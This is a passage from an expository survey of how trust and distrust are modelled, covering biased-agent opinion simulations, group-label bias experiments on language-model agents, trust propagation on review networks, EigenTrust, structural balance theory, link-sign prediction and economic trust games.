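In the judges model, a judge's party affects both its opinions and its initial trust. Caticha and colleagues instead gave each agent a label, A or B, unrelated to its opinions or reliability. Starting distrust is random and does not depend on the label. The label takes effect when a listener hears a message.

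Some of the listeners are biased. A biased listener first works out how far it agrees with the message, which gives the agreement field h_w, and then shifts the result:

perceived agreement = h_w + b, if the speaker has the same label

perceived agreement = h_w − b, if the speaker has the other label

The listener then updates its opinion and its distrust as if the shifted value were the true one. A positive b favours the listener's own group, and a negative b the other group. Each agent has the same chance f of being biased, whatever its label. Both b and f influence how all 9,900 distrust values in a society of 100 agents develop.

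When b is 1, a listener that mildly disagrees with a trusted speaker from its own group (h_w = −0.5) perceives mild agreement (+0.5), so its distrust falls instead of rising. It also perceives mild agreement with a trusted speaker from the other group as disagreement, so its distrust rises instead of falling.

Whether a listener moves towards or away from what it hears depends only on whether it trusts the speaker. The bias changes the size of the step immediately, but changes its direction only after turning trust into distrust or the reverse.

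This theory of prejudice assumes that biased agents misjudge how far others agree with them. It does not cover a person who fully understands and agrees with an outsider but still expects to be cheated. A modeller could represent that person by adding the shift to distrust instead of to perceived agreement. Agreement would then still lower distrust, so an outsider who kept agreeing could gradually earn the listener's trust. When the shift applies to perceived agreement, an outsider gains trust only if the real agreement is stronger than b. For a b of 1, the listener must already think the outsider's opinion at least 84 per cent likely to be right. This shift is also permanent, so a biased agent never learns from experience that the label is irrelevant.

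In their main simulations, Caticha and colleagues assume that both groups are equally prejudiced against each other. Their general formula has other terms, including one that depends only on the speaker's label. This term could represent a prejudice that everyone holds against one group, including that group's own members, but they set it to zero in the simulations they report.

### Four kinds of society

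To describe a whole society, Caticha and colleagues compare three things for every pair of agents. Opinion overlap runs from −1 for opposite opinions to +1 for identical ones. Mutual trust averages the pair's trust in each other, from −1 for complete distrust to +1 for complete trust. Group match is +1 if the labels are the same and −1 if they differ. Averaging products over all pairs gives three measures:

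opinion–trust = average of (opinion overlap × mutual trust)

trust–group = average of (mutual trust × group match)

opinion–group = average of (group match × opinion overlap)

For example, suppose Peter and Ruth have different labels and an opinion overlap of 0.8. Peter's trust in Ruth is 0.8 and hers in him is 0.2, so their mutual trust is 0.5. They contribute +0.4 to the opinion–trust measure, −0.5 to trust–group and −0.8 to opinion–group. Of the three, the trust–group measure detects discrimination, since it is high when agents trust their own group and distrust the other.

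These averages can be the same in different situations. If Peter trusts Ruth completely and she distrusts him completely, their mutual trust is 0, the same as for two agents with no view of each other. A high opinion–trust score also does not show how many camps there are, because a society where everyone agrees with and trusts everyone else would score as high as one with two hostile camps.

Caticha and colleagues simulated societies of 100 agents discussing five issues. They tried 300 values of b with 300 values of f and ran each combination twice. Each run had 4.95 million updates, enough for every agent to hear every other about 500 times. Four kinds of society emerged:

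| Society | Bias | Opinion–trust | Trust–group | Opinion–group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated out-group favouritism | Negative b, many biased agents | Near 0 | Negative | Near 0 |
| Polarisation without discrimination | b near 0, or few biased agents | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Discrimination with opposed opinions | Positive b, nearly all agents biased | Positive | Positive | Positive |
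| Discrimination without opposed opinions | Positive b, biased and unbiased agents mixed | Positive | Positive | Near 0 |

"Frustrated" is a term from physics for relationships that cannot all be consistent with each other. If agents distrust their own group and trust the other, two As distrust each other but both trust the same B. Each A then learns from a B that also learns from the other A. Three As all distrust one another, so each learns the opposite from two agents who distrust each other. No division into two camps satisfies these relationships, and opinions stay disordered. Favouring one's own group causes no such conflict, since the two groups can become the two camps.

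When a society discriminates but its groups do not hold opposed opinions, biased agents decide whom to trust by group label, while unbiased agents maintain a division of opinion unrelated to those labels. A biased agent therefore trusts members of its own group who disagree with each other, and their conflicting messages prevent the groups from developing separate views.

To test whether this was only a stage on the way to opposed opinions, Caticha and colleagues extended the runs from 500 to a million interactions for each speaker and listener. They did this in twelve societies of 40 agents, with a b of 1 and half the agents biased. The opinion–group measure rose only from 0.033 to 0.034, whereas it reached 0.60 with a b of 0.5 and every agent biased. Increasing the population from 40 to 60 agents changed the two group measures by at most 0.02.

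The number of issues mattered more. With five issues, only part of each agent's opinions can change, which limits how alike or opposed two agents can become. This limit disappears with 100 issues. The same four kinds of society appeared, but discrimination with opposed opinions occupied most of the range in which agents favour their own group.

Agents with no bias still polarise. In eight societies of 400 unbiased agents, opinion overlap started close to zero for nearly every pair and ended clearly positive or negative, while trust ended near +1 or −1. Agreement and trust reinforced each other, so chance differences at the start determined which camp each agent joined.

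The random starting values probably contribute to this result, since about half of the relationships begin with distrust. If all members began by trusting each other firmly, like the courteous and certain judges, the society might well reach agreement instead. In a related test with 40 agents, Caticha and colleagues made listeners perceive every message as more agreeable, whoever sent it. The society reached consensus when enough agents had this tendency, while the opposite tendency produced widespread distrust.

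A test of one agent therefore cannot show what its society will be like. Suppose a tester finds that an agent has a b of 0.5. If every other agent shares this bias, the society will divide along the labels into groups with opposed opinions. If hardly any do, it will divide into camps unrelated to the labels. The society may still be polarised even if the tester finds no bias in the agent.

Experiments with language models have found similar gaps between individual and collective behaviour. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, found that groups of agents could develop biases that the agents did not show individually. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that interaction could also magnify or overturn individual biases, depending on the number of agents. However, the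 agents in these experiments were developing shared conventions and did not keep distrust values for each other.

### Do arbitrary labels affect language models?

Caticha and colleagues built the bias into their agents, so their simulations show what it would do, not whether it exists. Psychologists test for it in people with minimal-group experiments, which Henri Tajfel and colleagues introduced in 1971. Participants are divided into meaningless groups, yet still tend to give more to their own group. *Toward a social psychology of AI* (Lee, 2026) reports the same bias in language-model agents that divided points between members of two groups.

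In the longer simulation with starting values of 0.5, Lee gave agents the invented labels Kappa and Tilon. The agents were six language models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards. When the labels were hidden, agents' trust in the two groups differed by at most 0.008. When the labels were visible, agents trusted their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100 depending on the model. They favoured their own group mainly by complimenting or cooperating with its members more and choosing neutral actions towards the other group, and they did not criticise or gossip more.

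That is weaker evidence of distrust than it may appear. With visible labels, agents running on the Falcon model ended with an average trust of 0.670 in their own group and 0.624 in the other. Both values are well above the starting 0.5, so trust in outsiders also rose, but more slowly. Lee's program also fixed how much each action changed trust, so the size of the gap depends partly on those rules.

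The points experiments have a different weakness, which is that agents gave up nothing by giving points in any of the published versions (Chen, 2026, *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*). Chen compared this design with one in which agents could keep points for themselves, measuring favouritism as the points an agent gave to a member of its own group minus those it gave to a member of the other, out of ten. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the model on which Caticha and colleagues tested their update rule, a bare label produced 7.0 points of favouritism when agents could not keep points and 1.9 when they could. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost none in either version.

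Refusals can also distort these experiments. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the model gpt-oss-120B refused to divide rewards between named groups in 23.8 per cent of trials, but in only about 2 per cent when the prompt gave it a personality. An average over the remaining answers could overstate or understate the bias, depending on which trials the model refuses.

Giving points also differs from trust, since an agent may be generous to someone it would never believe. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, come closer to Caticha and colleagues' idea of bias in how agents receive messages. They gave 12 language models questions with one correct answer, and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 16.4 per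 cent when the model and the other participants all belonged to "Group Blue", and fell to 4.2 per cent when the model was in "Group Blue" but the others were in "Group Green".

A further test suggests that the models sometimes treated an outsider's support for an answer as a reason against it. Soffer and colleagues added one participant who gave the correct answer. Across three kinds of grouping, including humans versus AI systems, models facing a wrong majority from their own group accepted its answer 16.7 per cent of the time. When an outsider gave the correct answer, this rose to 21.4 per cent. If the models had merely ignored the outsider, the rate would not have risen.

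The effect of the colour labels mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. They then accepted the wrong answer 6.7 per cent of the time without labels, 8.0 per cent when it came from their own group and 4.8 per cent when it came from the other group. A modeller estimating b from such data would get different values for the same language model depending on how it was told to answer.

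Chen's results raise a larger problem for a fixed b. After ten rounds of dividing points in groups of eight, Luna's favouritism rose by 8.0 points, even though giving now meant a loss for the giver. Chen then replaced the real rounds with invented histories. Luna favoured its own group by 8.8 points if it had seen each group favour itself, and by only 0.3 if everyone had divided points equally. It favoured the other group by 8.7 points if it had seen its own group do so. All 15 OpenAI models changed direction in this way, although the smallest did so only slightly. Most also preferred an outsider who had been generous to them over a member of their own group who had been mean.

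In Caticha and colleagues' model, each agent's bias stays fixed, and the society's behaviour follows from it. Chen's agents largely acquired their bias from the behaviour they observed. When GPT-6 Astra played with copies of itself, it almost always divided points equally, so it had no favouritism to copy. After reading an invented history of two groups that each favoured their own members, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. To represent agents like these, a modeller would have to choose a starting value for b and let it change with what each agent has seen.

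## Judging people through third parties: why distrust does not pass along like trust

An agent can often judge a stranger better by asking someone who knows them than by relying on a crude group label. If Irene trusts Ann, and Ann trusts Bob, Irene has some reason to trust Bob. Song and Barber describe trust in online networks as weakening as it passes along such connections, and many models fill in missing trust values this way.

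Distrust is harder to pass along than trust. Suppose Irene distrusts Ann, and Ann distrusts Bob. Bob may be honest, and Ann may dislike him because he exposed her. Ann may be a poor judge of people, in which case Irene has learned nothing about Bob. Or Bob may be so dishonest that even Ann avoids him.

The right conclusion depends on why Irene distrusts Ann. Suppose Irene treats distrust as the chance that a speaker reverses the truth, as in the learning rule described earlier, and initially thinks Bob is as likely to be reliable as not. If Ann reverses the truth nine times in ten, her warning makes Bob 90 per cent likely to be reliable. If Ann's judgements are no better than coin tosses, the chance stays at 50 per cent. A program that stores only "Irene distrusts Ann" cannot distinguish these cases.

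### Trust and distrust on a review site

Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004), in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, tested several ways of passing distrust along a chain of users, with data from Epinions, a review website where users could mark each other as trusted or distrusted. Epinions paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews, which encouraged cheating. It added the distrust option about six months after it opened, partly to deal with the cheating.

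The data covered 131,829 users and 841,372 marks, of which 85 per cent expressed trust. Each user could have marked all the others, so users made about one in 20,000 of the possible marks.

Guha and colleagues put the marks into two matrices, which are tables with a row and a column for every user. An entry in the trust matrix T is 1 if the row's user trusts the column's user, and the distrust matrix D works the same way. If B is a matrix of beliefs, multiplying B by itself gives all the two-step chains. With B equal to T, Irene's entry for Bob in the result is the number of people she trusts who trust Bob. Three other products of matrices capture less direct evidence:

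| Evidence that Irene should trust Bob | Multiply B by | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Irene trusts Ann, who trusts Bob | B | 0.4 |
| Irene trusts Carl, and Ann trusts both Carl and Bob | BᵀB | 0.4 |
| Irene and Bob both trust Ann | Bᵀ | 0.1 |
| Irene trusts Ann, and Ann and Bob both trust Carl | BBᵀ | 0.1 |

Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped. Adding the four with these weights gives a combined matrix C, and multiplying C by itself k times follows longer chains. Distrust can enter in three ways:

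- Ignored: B = T, and the result is Cᵏ.
- One step: B = T, and the result is Cᵏ × (T − D).
- Passed along: B = T − D, and the result is Cᵏ.

With one-step distrust, Irene can follow a chain of trust to Ann and accept Ann's warning about Bob, but the chain ends there, so she ignores whom Bob trusts or distrusts. When distrust is passed along, two distrusts, each a negative number, multiply to a positive one, so Irene ends up trusting the people Bob distrusts.

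Passing distrust along can also make people distrust themselves. If Irene trusts Ann, Ann trusts Bob and Bob distrusts Irene, the signs around the loop multiply to a negative number, and Irene ends up distrusting herself. Guha and colleagues describe an alternative that adds the values instead of multiplying them, so that someone distrusted by a person you distrust ranks even lower. It does this by replacing each +1 with e (about 2.72) and each −1 with 1/e (about 0.37) before multiplying. A chain of two trusts then scores 7.4, one of each scores 1, and two distrusts score 0.14. But a stranger with no chain to you still scores 0, and so ranks below someone distrusted by a person you distrust. Guha and colleagues did not include this version in their tests.

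They hid one mark at a time and predicted it from the rest, for 3,250 marks and 81 combinations of settings. Always predicting trust would be wrong 15.3 per cent of the time on these marks, so they also reported errors on a balanced set with 498 marks of each kind. The table gives the errors after 20 steps for two of the combinations:

| Distrust | All four kinds of evidence, majority rule: all marks | Same, balanced set | Direct chains only, overall cut-off: all marks | Same, balanced set |
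|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 7.7% | 18.0% | 15.3% | 50.0% |
| One step | 6.4% | 14.7% | 11.9% | 25.1% |
| Passed along | 7.9% | 18.0% | 36.5% | 45.2% |

The majority rule and the overall cut-off both turn a computed score into a label of trust or distrust. The cut-off labels the top-scoring users as trusted, so that the share of trusted users matches the share in the data. The majority rule ranks Bob by computed score among the people Irene has already marked, and gives him the label most common among those ranked near him. The choice between the two methods often mattered more than how distrust was handled.

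With direct chains and the overall cut-off, passing distrust along produced more than twice the error of always predicting trust. One-step distrust had the lowest error of the three treatments in all nine combinations that used only the result after 20 steps. This consistent result is more convincing than the lowest error overall, 6.4 per cent, because that figure is the best of 81 attempts on the same marks.

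One-step distrust lost its advantage in some of the combinations that added up the results of every step and gave short chains more weight. With all four kinds of evidence, the majority rule and the steepest discount for longer chains, passing distrust along was wrong 7.4 per cent of the time, compared with 9.2 per cent for one-step distrust. Reversing the judgement of someone you distrust may therefore be tolerable over one or two links and cause most of its errors over long chains.

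### How a known cheat comes to look like a stranger

Negative numbers also cause trouble for methods that treat trust as a probability. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed for file-sharing networks, avoids the problem by removing them. Each user counts the good files received from another user and subtracts the bad ones. The program sets any negative result to zero and divides by the user's total:

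share of trust = max(good − bad, 0) ÷ sum of max(good − bad, 0) over all users

A user's shares add up to 1, which prevents a dishonest user from giving friends enormous scores. To learn about someone else, the user asks acquaintances and weights their answers by how much it trusts them:

Irene's second-hand trust in Bob = sum over acquaintances of (Irene's share for the acquaintance × the acquaintance's share for Bob)

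Suppose a network has three users, Ann, Bob and Irene. Ann has sent Irene nine good files and one bad one. In one version, Bob has sent Irene one good file and nine bad ones, and in the other, Bob and Irene have never dealt with each other. In both versions, Ann's record is +6 for Irene and +2 for Bob, so she gives Irene a 0.75 share of her trust and Bob 0.25.

| | Bob has cheated Irene | Bob is a stranger to Irene |
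|---|---|---|
| Irene's record with Ann | +8 | +8 |
| Irene's record with Bob | −8 | 0 |
| Irene's record with Bob, negatives set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Irene's shares for Ann and Bob | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Irene's trust in Bob after asking Ann | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 |

Irene has received nine bad files from Bob, yet she trusts him exactly as much as she would a stranger. Later rounds of asking cannot restore the difference between Bob and a stranger, because they start from the same shares. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and also point out that shares are only relative. Ann would have a share of 1 even if her record with Irene were +1, because Irene has nobody else to trust.

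Irene's computer still holds the original record. Bob would need nine more good files to earn a positive score from her under his old name, but only one under a new name. A cheat therefore still gains by changing identity, although Kamvar and colleagues wanted newcomers to have no advantage.

If Irene had dealt only with cheats, all her scores would be zero and her shares undefined. EigenTrust would have her trust a few users chosen in advance, such as the network's designers, just as it does for someone who has dealt with nobody. These users also receive part of everyone else's trust, which makes it harder for a group of dishonest users to keep all the trust among themselves. In simulations, the method greatly reduced bad downloads even when as many as 70 per cent of users belonged to such a group. The method works because the aim is to find good sources of files, and a user loses little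 by avoiding strangers as well as cheats.

After enough rounds of asking, EigenTrust gives each user one score that everybody shares, so Irene and Ann can no longer hold different views of Bob. A simulated society usually needs to allow such differences. Song and Barber add that reputation methods of this kind are vulnerable to people who open many false accounts, collude or post fake reviews.

### Why complete balance leaves at most two camps

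The rule that an enemy's enemy is a friend has a longer history in psychology. Heider (1946), in *Attitudes and Cognitive Organization*, proposed that people find some combinations of liking and disliking uncomfortable and tend to change them. For example, someone wants two friends to like each other. If they don't, the person may try to reconcile them or drop one of them. Among three people who all have an opinion of one another, and whose feelings are mutual, there are four possibilities:

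| Relationships among three people | Signs multiplied | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|
| All like each other | + + + = + | Yes |
| One person likes two people who dislike each other | + + − = − | No |
| Two friends dislike the same person | + − − = + | Yes |
| All dislike each other | − − − = − | No |

Heider was unsure about the last row. He noticed that liking in a balanced group behaves like the equals sign. If a = b and b = c, then a = c. If a = b but b ≠ c, then a ≠ c. But if a ≠ b and b ≠ c, then a and c may be equal or different. Irene faces the same uncertainty when she distrusts Ann and Ann distrusts Bob. Heider called the all-negative case "too indetermined" to be a good balance and left it out of his definition.

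Cartwright and Harary (1956), in *Structural Balance*, extended the idea to groups of any size. They called a group balanced if the signs around every closed loop multiply to a positive number. A balanced group always divides into two camps, one of which may be empty, with liking inside each camp and disliking between them.

The proof is short when everyone has an opinion of everyone else. Ann and everyone she likes form one camp, and everyone she dislikes forms the other. Two people Ann likes must like each other, or the three would form the unbalanced triad in the second row. Two people she dislikes must like each other, or all three would dislike each other, which is also unbalanced. Someone she likes and someone she dislikes must dislike each other, or the triad would have just one negative sign. If Ann dislikes nobody, the second camp is empty and everyone likes everyone else.

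The limit of two hostile camps assumes that a triad of three people who all dislike each other is unbalanced. If such a triad can last indefinitely, a group can split into three or more camps.

Balance also determines whether distrust can be passed along consistently. Cartwright and Harary considered groups in which a person's influence has the intended effect on people they like and the opposite effect on people they dislike. In a balanced group, every chain between the same two people has the same sign, so it doesn't matter whom a message passes through. In an unbalanced group, Irene may hear through one acquaintance that she should trust Bob and through another that she should not. The loop that made Irene distrust herself is unbalanced, because its signs multiply to a negative number.

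Cartwright and Harary also insisted that "not liking" differs from "disliking". They drew no line between people who have no relationship and a negative line between people who dislike each other. Their reanalysis of an earlier experiment by Jordan supports this distinction. Participants had imagined 64 situations and rated how unpleasant each one was. Jordan had counted "has no sort of bond" as a negative relationship, and the average ratings were 46 for balanced situations and 57 for unbalanced ones. When Cartwright and Harary counted it as no relationship, the averages were 39 for balanced situations, 66 for unbalanced ones and 51 for those that no longer formed a loop. They chose this classification after seeing the experiment's results, so the reanalysis is a reason to distinguish strangers from enemies but not a test of the theory.

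### Why many issues delay the split

Alves and Caticha measured balance in their simulated societies. For each triad, they multiplied the three levels of trust around the loop, with +1 for complete trust and −1 for complete distrust. A triad with trusts of 0.8, −0.5 and −0.5 scores 0.2. They then averaged the scores over all triads and both directions around each loop. They calculated a similar measure from how closely the agents' opinions matched. A society with two clear camps scores close to 1 on both measures, while a frustrated society, full of conflicting relationships, scores close to 0.

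Alves and Caticha simulated 20 agents with views on issues, each described by five numbers, and varied how many issues were under discussion. With few issues, the society soon divided into two camps that distrusted each other. The more issues there were, the longer the society stayed frustrated, possibly for much longer than an agent's lifetime. Distrust divided the agents before opinions did when there were few issues, but the order reversed when there were many.

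A simple count suggests why more issues make balance harder to reach. On a single yes-or-no question, three people can never all disagree with each other, because at least two must give the same answer. With three questions they can:

| | Move the office | Hire a manager | Cut the travel budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Peter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Irene | No | Yes | Yes |

Each pair agrees on one question and disagrees on two. If these people trust only those who mostly agree with them, all three will distrust each other, forming an unbalanced triad.

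The number of issues probably affects the order of events for a related reason. When two agents keep discussing the same few issues, they hear the same agreement or disagreement each time and soon form a firm view of each other. With many issues, the evidence about a speaker is mixed, so trust takes longer to settle.

Alves and Caticha compare this with accounts of American politics in which partisan camps hardened quickly while positions on economic policy changed little. The comparison is loose, because they had no measure of how many issues Americans were debating.

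Frustration seems to delay camps rather than prevent them. In the model by Caticha and colleagues, unbiased agents still polarised when there were more than three times as many issues as numbers describing each issue. The outcome also depends on the starting values. Alves and Caticha report that if all the agents strongly trust each other at first, the society typically reaches consensus, which corresponds to balance with an empty second camp.

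Balanced triads appear in these simulations because agreement and trust sort the agents into camps, even though no agent asks about a third party or reasons about its enemy's enemies. Balanced triads in a real network are therefore weak evidence that people pass distrust along.

### Predicting distrust in real networks

Real networks are only partly balanced. Gao, Song and Liu (2026), in *Polarity-Asymmetric Structural Calibration for Link Sign Prediction*, counted triads in five networks whose links are marked positive or negative. Two are Bitcoin trading platforms where users rate each other. Wiki-RfA records votes for and against people who want to become Wikipedia administrators, and Slashdot is a technology news site where users mark friends and foes. The fifth is Epinions. For each triad, they looked at the signs of two links and asked how often the third was positive:

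| Network | All links that are positive | Third link positive after two positives | After one of each | After two negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 93.6% | 95.7% | 63.5% | 86.6% |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 90.0% | 95.9% | 39.3% | 90.2% |
| Wiki-RfA | 77.9% | 88.1% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Slashdot | 77.4% | 94.9% | 46.5% | 68.5% |
| Epinions | 85.3% | 96.5% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

Trust passes along well, since a friend's friend is nearly always a friend. An enemy's enemy is also a friend in 67 to 90 per cent of cases, but most links in these networks are positive anyway. Two negative links make a positive third link less likely than average in every network except Bitcoin-OTC, where they make no real difference. On Epinions, for example, the share of positive links falls from 85 per cent overall to 70 per cent after two negatives. In every network except Wiki-RfA, however, the third link is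 more often positive after two negatives than after one negative and one positive. Someone your enemy distrusts is thus usually a better prospect than someone your friend distrusts or your enemy trusts, but no better than the average person with a link.

Researchers now mostly predict whether a link is positive or negative with graph neural networks, which learn from the pattern of positive and negative links around each user. Gao and colleagues' method also estimates how far to rely on regularities such as balance for each pair of users. To do this, it sorts all users into two clusters and checks whether the pair's position in the network fits with the two users being in the same cluster or in different ones.

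Gao and colleagues' method predicts 96.1 per cent of held-out signs correctly on Epinions, an error of 3.9 per cent compared with 6.4 per cent for Guha and colleagues in 2004. The comparison is rough because the two tests held out links differently. A stricter score, macro-F1, gives the much rarer distrust links as much weight as trust links. On this score, where 100 is perfect, the method reaches 91.9 on Epinions, compared with 91.5 for the best earlier method Gao and colleagues tested. On Wiki-RfA, the scores are 78.3 and 75.8. Distrust is now fairly predictable on Epinions, but noticeably less so on the other four networks, where the new method scores between 78.3 and 86.7.

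Predictions are less accurate for users with few connections. When Gao and colleagues trained their method on links between well-connected users and tested it on links between poorly connected ones, macro-F1 fell from 91.9 to 82.4 on Epinions and from 81.3 to 72.1 on Bitcoin-Alpha. This is a problem for modellers because newcomers have few connections, and they are the people an agent would most want to ask others about.

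The methods also leave out much of what a distrust variable contains. Gao and colleagues treat every link as mutual, so they cannot represent Peter distrusting Ruth while she trusts him. *A generalized motif-based Naïve Bayes model for sign prediction in complex networks* (2025) also drops the direction of links, along with the strength of the ratings that Bitcoin users gave each other. The output is then a plus or a minus for each pair of people, whereas a simulation needs each person's level of distrust toward the other.

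People also change. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) separates sign prediction, which assumes that each user's behaviour stays the same, from fraud detection, which must handle users whose behaviour changes. Catching a trader who builds up good ratings before cheating is a fraud detection problem, and a prediction based on his old links would recommend him.

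Finally, researchers can check a predicted sign only where one person has rated another. People rate those they have come across and have some reason to judge, so accuracy on these pairs is weak evidence of accuracy on the vast majority of pairs, who have never met. For most of those pairs, the correct value may be neither trust nor distrust, which a method with only two signs cannot predict.

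## Measuring trust with money and with survey questions: economics and sociology

Economists and sociologists who study trust give every participant the same choice or question, usually about a stranger, whereas users of a review site rate only people they have some reason to judge. Economists mostly observe what people do with money, while sociologists mostly ask people what they think of others. Both methods produce a number called "trust", but a person can score high on one and low on the other.

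### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, introduced the experiment that economists now call the trust game or the investment game. They put participants in two rooms and gave each of them $10. An investor in one room could send any part of her $10 to an anonymous trustee in the other. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent, and the trustee then decided how much to return. If the investor sends x and the trustee returns y, they end up with:

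investor's money = 10 − x + y

trustee's money = 10 + 3x − y

If the investor sends everything, the pair has $40 to share instead of $20. But each pair played only once, and not even the experimenters could find out who had sent or returned what, so the trustee had no reputation to protect. A trustee who cared only about money would return nothing, and an investor who expected this would send nothing.

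Thirty of the 32 investors sent something, and the average for all 32 was $5.16. *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (Cox, 2000) reports that trustees returned $4.66 on average, so investors ended up about 50 cents worse off than if they had kept their money. Of the 28 trustees whose investors had sent more than $1, twelve returned $1 or nothing and another twelve returned more than the investor had sent, according to EconPort's handbook summary of the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*.

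The amount an investor sends depends on more than what she expects the trustee to return. She breaks even when the trustee returns a third of the tripled money. If she cares only about her average earnings and expects the same share back whatever she sends, she should send all $10 when she expects more than a third and nothing when she expects less. But 25 of the 32 investors sent between $1 and $8, so something else must have influenced them, such as generosity or a dislike of risking everything.

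Berg and colleagues also ran the game with 28 new pairs, who first read a report of how the original 32 had behaved. Investors sent slightly more, $5.36 on average, and trustees returned an average of $6.46, enough to make sending profitable. The statistical evidence that trustees returned more than before is weak. If they did, they were more trustworthy than the original trustees, while investors' measured trust hardly changed.

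Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, combined data from 162 runs of the trust game, with more than 23,000 participants in total. They found that investors sent less when payment was random, when a simulated player took the trustee's part, or when the game was played in Africa. Trustees returned less if they were students, if they played both roles, or if the experimenters multiplied the money by a smaller number, but hiding participants' identities from the experimenters had no significant effect.

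These details affect comparisons between countries. In an earlier analysis of 84 runs, Johnson and Mislin, in *Cultures of Kindness*, attributed about 40 per cent of the variation in trust to differences in how experimenters ran the game. If investors in one country send less, they may be less trusting, or the experimenters there may have used a different payment rule.

### Separating generosity from expectation

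If an investor would happily give a stranger $4 and get nothing back, sending $4 in the trust game does not show trust. If she sends $7, the other $3 depends on what she expects the trustee to do. Cox therefore counts an action as trusting only if it creates a gain that the two people could share and exposes the trustor to a loss if the trustee takes too much. He measures the loss by how the trustor feels about the outcome, including any pleasure in the trustee's gain, and not by money alone.

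To separate the two motives, Cox compared three games, each with different participants:

- The ordinary trust game.
- A game in which the investor can send money, which the experimenters triple, but the trustee cannot return any.
- A game in which the investor makes no decision. The experimenters give the two players the amounts that pairs in the ordinary game had after the investor's choice, and the trustee may then give some money to the other player.

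The estimate of trust is how much more people send in the ordinary game than in the game without returns. The estimate of reciprocity, which here means repaying someone for a generous act, is how much more people return in the ordinary game than in the game where the investor makes no decision.

In the ordinary game, 13 of 32 investors sent all $10 and six sent nothing, according to EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, which summarises the 2004 version of Cox's study. The published counts imply an average of about $6. When trustees could not return anything, 19 of 30 investors still sent some money. *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness* (Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov, 2006) gives the average in that game as 36 per cent of the $10, or $3.60. Generosity could therefore account for about three-fifths of the money that an experimenter would normally record as trust.

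Trustees were generous too, and 13 of 32 gave money to the other player even though nobody had trusted them with it. Cox found that trustees returned more when the investor had chosen to send the money, but two later studies did not replicate this result. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the three games online with participants in the United States. Investors again sent less when they could get nothing back, but trustees who received money automatically did not return significantly less than those whom an investor had trusted. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, had already found this pattern among online workers. The evidence that investors act partly from trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that trustees return money because they were trusted.

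Cox's method subtracts one group's average from another's, which assumes that expectations simply add to generosity. Ashraf and colleagues avoided this assumption by having the same 359 students, in Russia, South Africa and the United States, play both kinds of game. On average, investors sent 45 per cent of their money in the trust game, and participants gave away 24 per cent when the recipient could return nothing. Generosity could again explain about half of the average amount sent.

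Ashraf and colleagues found, however, that expected returns explained most of the differences between investors in how much they sent, and generosity explained less. Both findings can be true. If everybody gives about $3 from generosity and optimists add another $5, generosity makes up much of the total, but expectations explain who sends more. Ranking people by the amount they send is therefore easier to justify than treating the amount itself as a level of trust.

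Ashraf and colleagues asked investors what they expected to get back but did not pay them for accurate answers, so the stated expectations may be unreliable. An investor who has decided to send a large amount may give an optimistic forecast to justify it. Even so, 38 per cent of those who sent money expected to get back less than they sent, so they were evidently not treating the game as a profitable investment.

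Attitudes to risk could also affect the amount sent, because an investor may think well of the trustee and still dislike uncertainty. The evidence is mixed. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) cites two studies in which people's choices between lotteries did not predict how much they sent. Later studies by Dean Karlan and Laura Schechter did find that people who took more risks sent more. A person might be relaxed about lotteries but wary of relying on people, because a lottery cannot betray anybody.

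### Why people want better odds from a person than from a lottery

Bohnet and Zeckhauser tested this with a simpler choice. A participant could take a safe $10, in which case the trustee also received $10, or rely on the trustee. The trustee could then honour that trust, which gave each of them $15, or betray it, which gave the participant $8 and the trustee $22.

Let p be the chance that the trustee honours trust. A participant who cares only about her average earnings is indifferent when relying pays the same as playing safe:

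15p + 8(1 − p) = 10

8 + 7p = 10

p = 2/7, or about 29 per cent

She should rely on the trustee if she thinks the chance is higher than this. The break-even chance is low because she could gain $5 but lose only $2.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked participants for the lowest chance of getting $15 that would make them give up the safe $10. If the actual chance was at least as high as a participant's answer, she took the gamble; otherwise, she received $10. Since her answer could not change the actual chance, she had no reason to exaggerate.

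Some participants relied on a trustee, and their actual chance was the share of trustees in the session who had chosen to honour trust. Others faced a lottery with the same payoffs and an actual chance of 29 per cent, which they did not know when they answered. In one version of the lottery, a second person made no decision but received the payments a trustee would have received.

| What decides between $15 and $8 | Participants who chose | Average lowest acceptable chance | Median |
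|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery that affects only the participant | 25 | 37% | 30% |
| A lottery that also pays a second person | 29 | 32% | 29% |
| A trustee's decision | 31 | 54% | 50% |

Participants demanded much better odds from a trustee than from either lottery. Since the lottery with a second person had the same payments as the trust game, neither generosity nor a dislike of unequal payments can easily explain the gap. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute it to betrayal aversion, an unwillingness to risk betrayal that goes beyond concern about losing the money.

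A person who values each dollar equally and demands a 54 per cent chance is treating betrayal as if it left her with about $4.13 instead of $8. Being betrayed is therefore as bad for her as losing another $3.87, almost twice the $2 she would actually lose by giving up the safe payment. The same calculation for the lottery with a second person gives only 35 cents.

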